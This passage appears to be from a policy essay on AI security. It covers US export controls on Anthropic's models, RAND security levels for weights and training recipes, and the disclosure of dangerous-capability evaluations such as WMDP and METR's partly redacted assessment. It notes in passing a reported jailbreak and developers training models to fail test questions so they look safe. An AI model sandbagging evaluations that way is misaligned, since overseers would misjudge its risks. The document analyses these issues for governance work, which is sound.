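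The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The main objection is that nothing was exported, because the weights stayed on their servers and users received only the model's answers. BIS's three advisory opinions on remote access support this view, and the Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if BIS already had the power it claimed. The Diffusion Rule, the only regulation BIS had written for models, had not restricted remote use either.

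The government could reply that a model's answers may contain controlled technology, such as the details of a working attack. Mayer Brown consider a narrow reading of this kind, in which BIS was trying to control what these two models could produce rather than models in general. That theory would be more defensible, but it does not explain why a foreign user needed a licence to have Fable 5 draft a letter.

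It is also unclear what the letter controlled. Information counts as technology under the EAR only in relation to some other item, and the letter did not name one. Commerce had previously treated model weights as controllable, but it had never treated a model itself that way.

The military-intelligence provision is also a poor fit for a worldwide order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls it unprecedented to use that worry to restrict every foreign person regardless of country. The best defence of the order is that a Chinese agency could get access through a front company in a friendly country. That risk supports checking customers more than checking nationality, because the agency could also use an American front company, which a rule about foreign persons would miss.

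*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. An unpublished letter that gave no details of the government's concern would fall well short of that standard.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, challenged the order in court on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) notes that the company argued the government had exceeded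 its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic did not join the case, and thanked the administration for working with it to resolve the matter.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, while the case was pending. That gave Legion the main thing it wanted and probably made its claim moot, because courts rarely rule on orders that no longer apply. The objections to the order remain untested in court, and the government could cite the same provisions again.

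### How the order ended

The first of two steps to ease the restrictions came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. His letter, which Reddie quotes, exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The more widely used Fable 5 remained unavailable.

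Anthropic then added a filter that blocks the technique Amazon had reported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, reviewed the safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access would return the next day. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is revealing because no statute requires a company to get a commercial model approved. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

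The government has leaned towards voluntary arrangements for releases. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter, had set up a way for developers to work with the government on new frontier models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The request was hard to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed, calling the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

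Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could make controls more predictable by identifying the technical features of a model that cause concern and publishing them in a temporary category of the control list. Every developer would then know whether the controls applied to its models. BIS's November rule instead removed the only entry for weights and left foreign use of American models to arrangements between the government and the companies.

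### The Corson criteria

The Corson panel wrote its four criteria for university research, but they are useful for judging whether to restrict a model's weights or access to the model.

| Criterion | Unpublished frontier weights | Monitored access to the same model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid development and a short path to use | Met; the model is ready to run | Met | Met |
| Direct military use, or civil and military uses involving production techniques | Probably met if the model can write working attacks | Met only as far as safeguards fail | Depends on the model |
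| Significant military benefit to an adversary in the near term | Probably met while the lead lasts | Doubtful | Little that a restriction could prevent |
| No other source, or only sources that guard it equally well | Met for some months | Met for some months | Not met |

Frontier weights meet the criteria about as well as any AI artifact does. They fit the last criterion least well, because an American lead of three to seven months is short by the standards of the 1980s, when the panel was thinking about chip factories. Still, keeping weights on guarded servers can be worthwhile even for a few months, because it adds little burden when companies already do it for commercial reasons.

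Access to a model, unlike possession of its weights, comes with conditions. An intelligence officer who queries Fable 5 through a front company has to get past its filters, leaves a record and can lose the account at any moment. The same officer with the weights would face none of these limits. Access therefore has a much smaller near-term military benefit than the weights, unless a jailbreak gives the user nearly everything the weights would. The June order made sense only if officials believed that a jailbreak had come close to doing this. A few minor flaws that other models could also find would not show that it had.

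The panel also preferred narrow restrictions, such as barring nationals of designated countries from particular projects. The June order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. Britain is a close ally and the institute is one of the leading testers of frontier models, so excluding it is hard to defend as a way of keeping hacking tools from China and Russia.

### Two universities

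Suppose researchers at two American universities want to know how language models find flaws in software. One group studies an open-weight model, and the other persuades a frontier company to let it study a closed one.

The first university downloads the weights of an American open-weight model and fine-tunes them on examples of repaired bugs. The original weights are published and fall outside the EAR, so anyone in the laboratory can use them. The fine-tuned weights are new, but if the team intends to publish them and is free to do so, they count as a result of fundamental research, and a Chinese doctoral student can work on them without anyone checking her nationality.

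The team may then decide to keep its version private because it has become alarmingly good at writing attacks. Once the team no longer intends to publish the new weights, they become subject to the EAR. In practice this changes little for the student, because no list entry covers the weights. But the university would need a licence to share them with a partner on the Entity List, which it would not have needed if it had put them online.

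The second university's model belongs to a company that intends to keep its weights secret. The weights, like borrowed code, remain subject to the EAR even when the results are not. Today a foreign student would probably need no licence to work with the model. If the model had been Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic would have needed a licence to keep giving access to the student, or to a Canadian or British colleague.

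Where the weights are stored matters more than the student's nationality. If the company sends a copy to the campus, the university has to guard a file that foreign intelligence services may want. Few universities could reach RAND's level 3, and a company that has spent heavily on security would be foolish to keep its least protected copy in a computer science department. The company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let the researchers run experiments there. With suitable software, they can read the model's internal activity and change parts of it as it runs, which is much of what they would do with the file.

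The drawback is that the research depends on the company, which can refuse an experiment. It can also withdraw the model halfway through a study, by choice or because the government orders it to. Other laboratories cannot repeat the work unless the company gives them access too. Anyone can check the first university's findings by downloading the same weights, although those findings are about a model that is roughly six months behind.

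## Training recipes and algorithmic insights

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its engineers' knowledge of training is spread across code, documents, chat messages and their memories. RAND published a study of how to protect this knowledge in July 2026, two years after its study of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights into three categories by the stage at which they improve a model.

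Pre-training insights include architectures such as the transformer, methods of cleaning data, and rules for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. Post-training insights improve an existing model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Inference insights get better answers out of a finished model or make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights at lower precision.

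A new pre-training method is of little use without a large cluster. But post-training and inference methods often need little compute, so a small team could use them to make an open-weight model more capable, including at dangerous tasks.

### A trick and a pipeline

The RAND study lists six properties of an insight. Four affect how hard it is to guard: its size, how many people have access to it, the medium that holds it and how much outsiders can observe. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a rival would want it. Suppose a company has kept secret both a batch-size finding like the K2 Team's and the whole pipeline that trains its best model.

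| Property | One-line trick | Whole training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence, which anyone can remember | Tens of thousands of lines of code, plus settings and logs |
| Access | Everyone who sets up training runs | Many people know a part, few know all of it |
| Medium | Memory, messages, a settings file | Code, internal documents, engineers' experience |
| Observability | Almost none from outside | Partial; speed, price and test scores give hints |
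| Transferability | High, after a quick test on the new model | Lower; the code may assume the company's own chips and software |
| Shelf life | Perhaps months, since a few dozen small runs can find it | Longer as a whole, though parts go out of date |

A company has some chance of protecting the pipeline because it is so large. Linwei Ding needed 14,000 pages to describe Google's computing systems, and better monitoring could have caught him. A company can't monitor a short insight that an engineer remembers, and such insights can still be important. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and point out that the transformer's central idea is compact enough to explain in a casual conversation.

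### The study behind the security levels

Twenty experts contributed to the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They rated how feasible various threats were for different kinds of attacker and how well defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and reviewed published cases. They used the gaps between threats and defences to calibrate five security levels, matched to the same five kinds of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights.

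Only one participant listed AI research as an area of expertise, and one listed AI safety. Four were security engineers, four had led security teams, and three specialised in human intelligence. The group therefore knew much more about preventing leaks than about how secrecy affects research. The ratings are also expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether a company at a given level would stop the attackers it is meant to stop.

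The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed about expensive physical measures. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought soundproofed and shielded rooms were essential for defending against foreign states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. The study takes no position on which insights a company should protect.

### What each level asks of researchers

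The study illustrates the levels with a researcher who chooses training data. She needs to know how the data affects the efficiency of her company's secret recipe, which belongs to another team.

At level 1, the company has ordinary office security, such as managed accounts and encrypted messages. Any employee can open another team's internal pages and read the whole training recipe.

Level 2 introduces sharing on a need-to-know basis. When an employee needs information from another team, her manager asks that team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs. The company also trains staff in security and follows a set procedure when someone leaves.

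At level 3, the training recipe has a codeword, and everyone who works on it signs a separate confidentiality agreement. If a colleague outside the group needs to know about the work, one of them writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. The company screens new staff, bans personal devices for AI research, spot-checks desks and uses software to flag unusual behaviour.

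At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and the recipient's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. Researchers need approval for foreign travel and can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Those with the most sensitive access must report relationships that could expose them to pressure.

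At level 5, a person with a question about the training recipe does not know who works on it. The person sends the question through an administrator, and someone eventually brings the answer on a storage device. Only people with government clearance or an equivalent check may see the most sensitive insights, which the company does not routinely share with foreign staff. Nobody works on these insights from home, and the company may forbid travel to some places and require some staff to live on site.

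Levels 1 and 2 cost little, and many frontier companies may already be there. Working under level 3 resembles working for a defence contractor. Levels 4 and 5 could damage the research they protect, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and level 5 bars anyone from working in two of the most sensitive areas at once. A company that relied on government clearances, which normally require citizenship, would also exclude permanent residents, to whom the deemed-export rule does not apply.

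Some companies are at least preparing for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, is a first draft of requirements that take years to meet. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The assets to protect include research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model, and the draft sorts staff into five tiers of vetting. It leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

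### What a lead is worth

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, a rival whose methods are *m* months behind needs 2^(*m*/*h*) times as much compute. With a halving time of eight months, a rival twelve months behind needs 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as much. A model that the leading company could train for $100 million would cost that rival about $280 million.

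The eight-month figure, which RAND uses, comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an analysis of 231 models. The analysis covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so it excludes later advances in reasoning models. The figure's 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, so a year's lead could be equivalent to having between 1.8 and 5.3 times the compute.

Newer estimates vary even more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain from algorithms at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which Gundlach also worked on, finds about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 9 times a year for models using the best methods of their time, with a range of 3 to 40.

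In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was that algorithmic progress across all training, including better data and post-training, is 10 times a year. His 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times, and he admits that his guess might vary from day to day.

The table converts these annual rates into the value of a lead. It includes a three-month lead because the best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by roughly that much.

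| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Value of a three-month lead | Value of a twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 1.1× | 1.6× |
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 1.3× | 2.8× |
| Price of running open models | 3× | 1.3× | 3× |
| Models with the best methods of their time | 9× | 1.7× | 9× |
| All training, including data and post-training | 10× | 1.8× | 10× |

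A thief would usually gain less than these figures suggest, because they cover the whole field's progress, including published methods. If public and secret methods contributed equal factors to a 2.8-fold gain, the secret ones would be equivalent to only about 1.7 times the compute. According to Epoch AI, better data also accounts for much of the gain, and possibly most of it. A rival who learns how a company filters its data still has to collect and filter its own.

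The gain from a stolen insight also depends on how much compute the thief has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older architecture to the transformer. That switch saved far more compute on large training runs than on small ones. In the experiments Ho discusses, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny by frontier standards, and applying the result to real models means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. If the result holds, a state with large data centres would gain much more from some stolen insights than a small group would.

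In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effect of company know-how from other influences on model performance. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Differences between companies explained 14% to 18% of the variation in scores. For the top models, 80% to 90% of performance came from the amount of compute. Know-how mattered more for small models, where the most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did.

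This is good evidence that chips matter more than secrets at the frontier, but it may understate how much secrets matter today. The compute estimate uses only a model's parameters and training tokens, so it probably misses much of the reinforcement learning that has since become important. The company effect also includes things that are not secret techniques, such as better datasets or help from a larger "teacher" model. And efficiency varied by a factor of more than 40 within companies, which suggests that even companies that have a recipe do not always get the best results from it.

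A 2.8-fold gain is still substantial for a country that cannot buy enough chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a year's lead in methods is worth about eight months of growth in compute.

### Who withholds and who publishes

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture, training data or training method. The company cited competition and safety. Other leading American developers have since become similarly guarded.

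An April 2025 *Financial Times* report on Google DeepMind gives the best account of how a company restricts publication. It drew on interviews with seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company embargoed some papers for six months and made researchers persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

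The company blocked other papers altogether. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about its Gemini models and papers with comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Security could explain blocking the first kind but not the second. Publication review is one of RAND's level 4 measures, and a company that adopts it to keep secrets from rivals can also use it to hide poor results.

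John Ioannidis's study of AI start-ups counted only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. Only 8 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers, according to a Chinese news report on the study, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). OpenAI's papers still received nearly 40% of all the citations in the study.

Many groups outside the leading American companies still publish their training recipes. The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained V3, a general-purpose model, and R1, a reasoning model. The K2 Team and the Swiss Apertus project published their recipes in much greater detail. A company that hides its methods therefore protects only its advantage over these published recipes.

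Even a full training recipe leaves out most of the cost of developing it. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek also used that hardware for other work, but a rival who reads the recipe avoids paying for many of the failed experiments.

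### How fast others rediscover a method

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The model worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it withheld the recipe and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

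On some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The technique behind them was one of the most valuable secrets in the field, but it gave its owner only about four months' head start.

The method behind o1 was unusually easy to rediscover. Anyone could see that o1 took longer over hard questions and answered them better, so OpenAI's rivals knew that the approach worked before they spent anything on it, whereas they could not have spotted a better batch size by using the model. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, R1 was not an entirely independent discovery, although OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which should have limited what DeepSeek could learn from it.

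In a broader estimate, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of performance halves about every two months. It draws a trend line for each performance level and averages the lines using subjective weights. Ho distrusts such lines because they often rest on a handful of models, so the figure of 60 could easily be several times too high. Even at 10 times a year, a follower could match today's frontier model next year with a tenth of the compute.

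These examples probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because outsiders learn about a secret method when somebody rediscovers it and cannot count the methods that nobody has found. The lasting efficiency differences that Mertens and colleagues found suggest that some know-how does stay within companies. The wartime graphite measurement shows that a secret can last for years when a rival has the wrong answer and no reason to check it.

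### Which law could reach a recipe

Trade-secret law already protects recipes that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and the measures in levels 1 and 2 would help the company show that it made those efforts. The law forbids theft but not independent discovery, so OpenAI could not have sued DeepSeek merely for working out how to train a reasoning model.

Trade-secret law protects a whole training pipeline better than a single algorithmic insight. An engineer who copies 10,000 files before joining a competitor leaves evidence. But if the competitor just changes its batch size a month after hiring him, his former employer will struggle to prove that he revealed anything, and the competitor can say that it ran its own tests. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer there can start the new job the next day.

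Export controls now have little effect on training recipes because the control list has no entry for them. BIS could change this by listing advanced models again and controlling the technology "required" to develop them. Companies would then have to decide whether a method is "peculiarly responsible" for a listed model's performance, which is hard when the same method improves small, unlisted models.

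BIS could instead list particular techniques, but the control list is public, so an entry precise enough for a company to recognise the technique would also reveal to everyone else what to look for. A vague entry, such as "methods that substantially improve training efficiency", would cover much of the work in a machine-learning department. BIS could avoid both problems by sending a single company a private is-informed letter, but it would first have to know about the technique.

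Any of these controls would mainly restrict what the company could tell its own foreign engineers, because explaining a listed technique to them, even in the United States, would be a deemed export. The company could still remove the technique from control by publishing it, unless BIS made an exception.

Classification could stop publication as well, but classifying privately funded recipes would require a new law, which would face serious constitutional objections. The government would also have to keep up with the field, because officials might spend three months deciding whether to classify a method and a laboratory abroad might publish it the next month.

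### The Corson criteria applied to recipes

A training method usually meets the first of the Corson panel's four criteria, since a company can use it in its next training run. It also meets the second if the resulting model has both military and civilian uses, because the method is a production technique.

Whether a training method gives an adversary a significant military benefit in the near term depends on the method and on who gets it. A Chinese company with a large cluster could use parts of a complete frontier pipeline within months, while a group without chips could do very little with it. Knowing the K2 Team's batch size would have no noticeable military effect.

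The criterion about other sources is the hardest to meet. A published recipe fails it immediately, and the approach behind o1 would have failed it after about four months. The panel would therefore have left almost all individual tricks unrestricted. It might have considered restricting a whole frontier pipeline, but only while no one else had one as good.

In 1982, the 60-day manuscript review that the panel proposed for gray areas was short compared with the life of a technology. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted four months, and 60 days is half of that, so even a brief review could now preserve a large part of a lead. It could also cause a university group to lose its claim to have been first.

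### Whether protection is worth the trouble

The main argument for protecting insights is that they outlast any one model. Stolen weights become outdated when the next model appears, whereas a better training method can improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an adversary that learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. The adversary could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful, even though it would have gained no finished model.

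DeepSeek's success shows that a capable team can find a promising approach once it knows that one exists, but not that the team could reproduce the thousands of smaller decisions in a training pipeline or a competitor's records of what failed. Those records may be the best thing to guard, since they are bulky, outsiders cannot infer them from the finished model, and they would save a rival a great deal of computing time.

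A short lead could become more valuable if progress speeds up. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to automating its own AI research. If the halving time fell from eight months to two, a three-month lead would be worth 2.8 times the compute, as much as a twelve-month lead under the older estimate.

The opposing argument is that secrecy gains very little time and does a lot of harm. Engineers change jobs, competitors can infer from products which approaches work, and other laboratories publish methods that are nearly as good. If compute explains most of the difference between frontier models, a government worried about China would do better to control chips than to restrict what researchers tell each other. A company that splits its researchers into sealed groups may also slow its own progress more than anyone else's. If level 5 security cut a company's annual efficiency gain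 from 2.8 times to 2 times, the company would be about 30% less efficient after one year than it could have been, and about half as efficient after two.

That objection is convincing for single ideas and for the highest security levels, but it is much weaker against cheap measures that protect a whole pipeline, such as need-to-know sharing and limits on bulk copying. These measures work if they make a rival spend the months and computing power needed to rediscover a method, even if the method does not stay secret forever.

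## Evaluations and safety research

A company that keeps a training method secret mostly hurts other developers. Secret evaluations affect more people, because governments and the public rely on evaluations to judge how dangerous a model is. An evaluation's makers can, however, publish some parts of it and withhold others.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation's method covers what the test measures and how testers give it to the model and score it. The other parts of the evaluation are the questions, the answers, a baseline from human experts, the model's raw outputs and the overall score.

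| Part | Use to someone checking the result | Use to a developer training to the test | Use to someone seeking harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Shows whether the test measures a real danger | Reveals which skills count | Little |
| Questions | Expose ambiguous or badly chosen items | High, since a model can memorise them | Some, since they show where experts expect a novice to get stuck |
| Answers | Expose marking errors | Very high | High if they solve practical problems |
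| Expert baseline | Gives the score a meaning | A target | Almost none |
| Raw outputs | Show guesses, refusals and marking errors | High, since a weaker model can train on them | High where the model is right |
| Score | Little without the other parts | A target | Shows which model to use |

A developer can make its model look capable by training it on a test's answers, or make it look safe by training it to get those particular questions wrong without removing the underlying knowledge.

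The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment failed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, introduced it with other groups in 2025. They published the method, which gives attackers almost no useful information but lets outside virologists judge whether the test measures the skill a would-be attacker lacks.

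The makers kept the question set private. Publishing it would show which steps experts find hard, and developers could train on it. The answers are more dangerous, because a correct explanation of why a virus failed to grow would help anyone trying to grow one. Raw model outputs may be worse than the answer key, since models often explain their answers at length in plain language. But without those outputs, outsiders can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or guessed.

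The expert baseline and the scores are safe to publish. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions that matched their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Readers need the experts' average to interpret o3's score, because 44% would otherwise look like a poor result.

Cyber tests are easier to publish because their questions can go out of date in a way that questions about growing a virus don't. Test makers can use flaws that the software's developer has already fixed, so the questions lose most of their value to attackers as people update their software.

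### How WMDP screened its questions

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that developers were holding back research on reducing misuse by keeping their tests private. They released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (later papers count 3,668), which cost over $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because they test knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it.

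At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped these immediately. Most worries concerned biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects for hazards. Outside lawyers then helped the team assess the release against the EAR and the ITAR. The ITAR check probably mattered, because companies took part in the project and the ITAR's provision for fundamental research covers only universities.

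The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them to test the public ones. If the public questions were a good proxy for the withheld ones, a model should score about the same on both sets. Two open-weight models did, both before and after the team trained them to forget hazardous biology. This suggests that a public test can measure dangerous knowledge without including the most sensitive questions. The evidence covers only two models and one project's questions, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can guide someone through a whole procedure.

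Unlearning, which trains a model to forget, cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. It also removed knowledge of introductory virology that students need. Because the questions and models were public, other researchers could try to recover the removed knowledge. Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed that training on only ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge in a model treated with RMU, the WMDP team's next method.

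Researchers still use the public questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new unlearning method against RMU on the same Zephyr-7B, so readers can compare its results with those from 2024. But Zephyr-7B is tiny by current standards, and developers have had more than two years to train on the questions. Tests of frontier models in dangerous areas of biology rely more on private questions and outside specialists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio as one of the company's evaluators.

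### Nuclear questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has no nuclear section, and the Atomic Energy Act is a likely reason. The Act makes data on nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it is created, so a physicist at an AI company who wrote a good question about weapon design, with the right answer, might create secret data without ever having seen any. She also couldn't easily check her answer, because an official who confirmed it would be disclosing a secret.

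Companies have therefore left much of this testing to the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Anthropic said in 2025 that NNSA gave it only high-level results and guidance, and that it did not publish them, so the public has to trust both the agency and the company.

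In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic developed a filter to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs it could share with staff without security clearance, and Anthropic used the list to write hundreds of artificial prompts. The filter caught about 95% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Real users are less predictable than artificial prompts, but the method let Anthropic build the filter without learning the secrets it protects.

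### What METR saw at Anthropic

Companies also withhold evidence because it would help competitors. The clearest example is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

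METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

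Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up competitors' work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

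Outsiders can still question how METR analysed the index, and the published range shows how much the answer depends on that analysis. But they have to accept the company's scores for its unreleased models, which matter a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is probably the most important finding for what happens next, but readers have to take it on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

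Even so, METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report revealed something the public would have missed. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

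Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because figures showing which parts of research AI has accelerated would help a rival decide where to use it. The company had faced the same problem earlier, when it attributed the gains in its Mythos Preview model to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement in which the company called its most direct evidence "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". But a company could give this reason for withholding almost any evidence about fast progress, including evidence that embarrasses it, and outsiders can't tell whether the reason is genuine.

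Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September against relying on private judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to check a company against. Researchers could develop standards by arguing over the evidence, but they need to see it first. Mowshowitz would have accepted the redactions if they were necessary to get the report, and wants Congress to subpoena the rest.

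### Terms of access

The terms under which evaluators work vary a good deal, even between the same two organisations.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | Control over what they published |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Companies approved the release of non-public evidence but had no editorial control |
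| METR's review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| METR's assessment of research acceleration | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose the effect |
| British and US government institutes | Models before release and their safeguards | Voluntary agreements, with few public terms |
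| The EU's AI Office | Models it asks for, including source code | Set by law, with duties to protect trade secrets |

The pilot involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces its terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning, also did not affect the conclusions.

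A right of veto is worrying even if the company never uses it, because evaluators may soften their criticism in advance. Anthropic redacted nothing in the misalignment review, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company's feedback changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) was also willing to criticise the company in a review of the February risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

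METR's later access was therefore much deeper than in the misalignment review, but the public saw less of the decisive evidence. Some of this trade-off may be unavoidable, since a company will show an evaluator more if the details can stay unpublished. That makes the evaluator's right to disclose how much a finding depends on redacted evidence very important. Without it, readers of the November assessment would not have known that most of the best evidence was missing.

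Government institutes have access to information that METR doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in Washington can draw on officials with security clearances, which helps them test models for nuclear risks and use intelligence about attackers. Their access to models depends on the companies' consent and on politics. The June order, for example, cut the British institute off from Anthropic's new models. The EU has stronger powers on paper, because its AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses.

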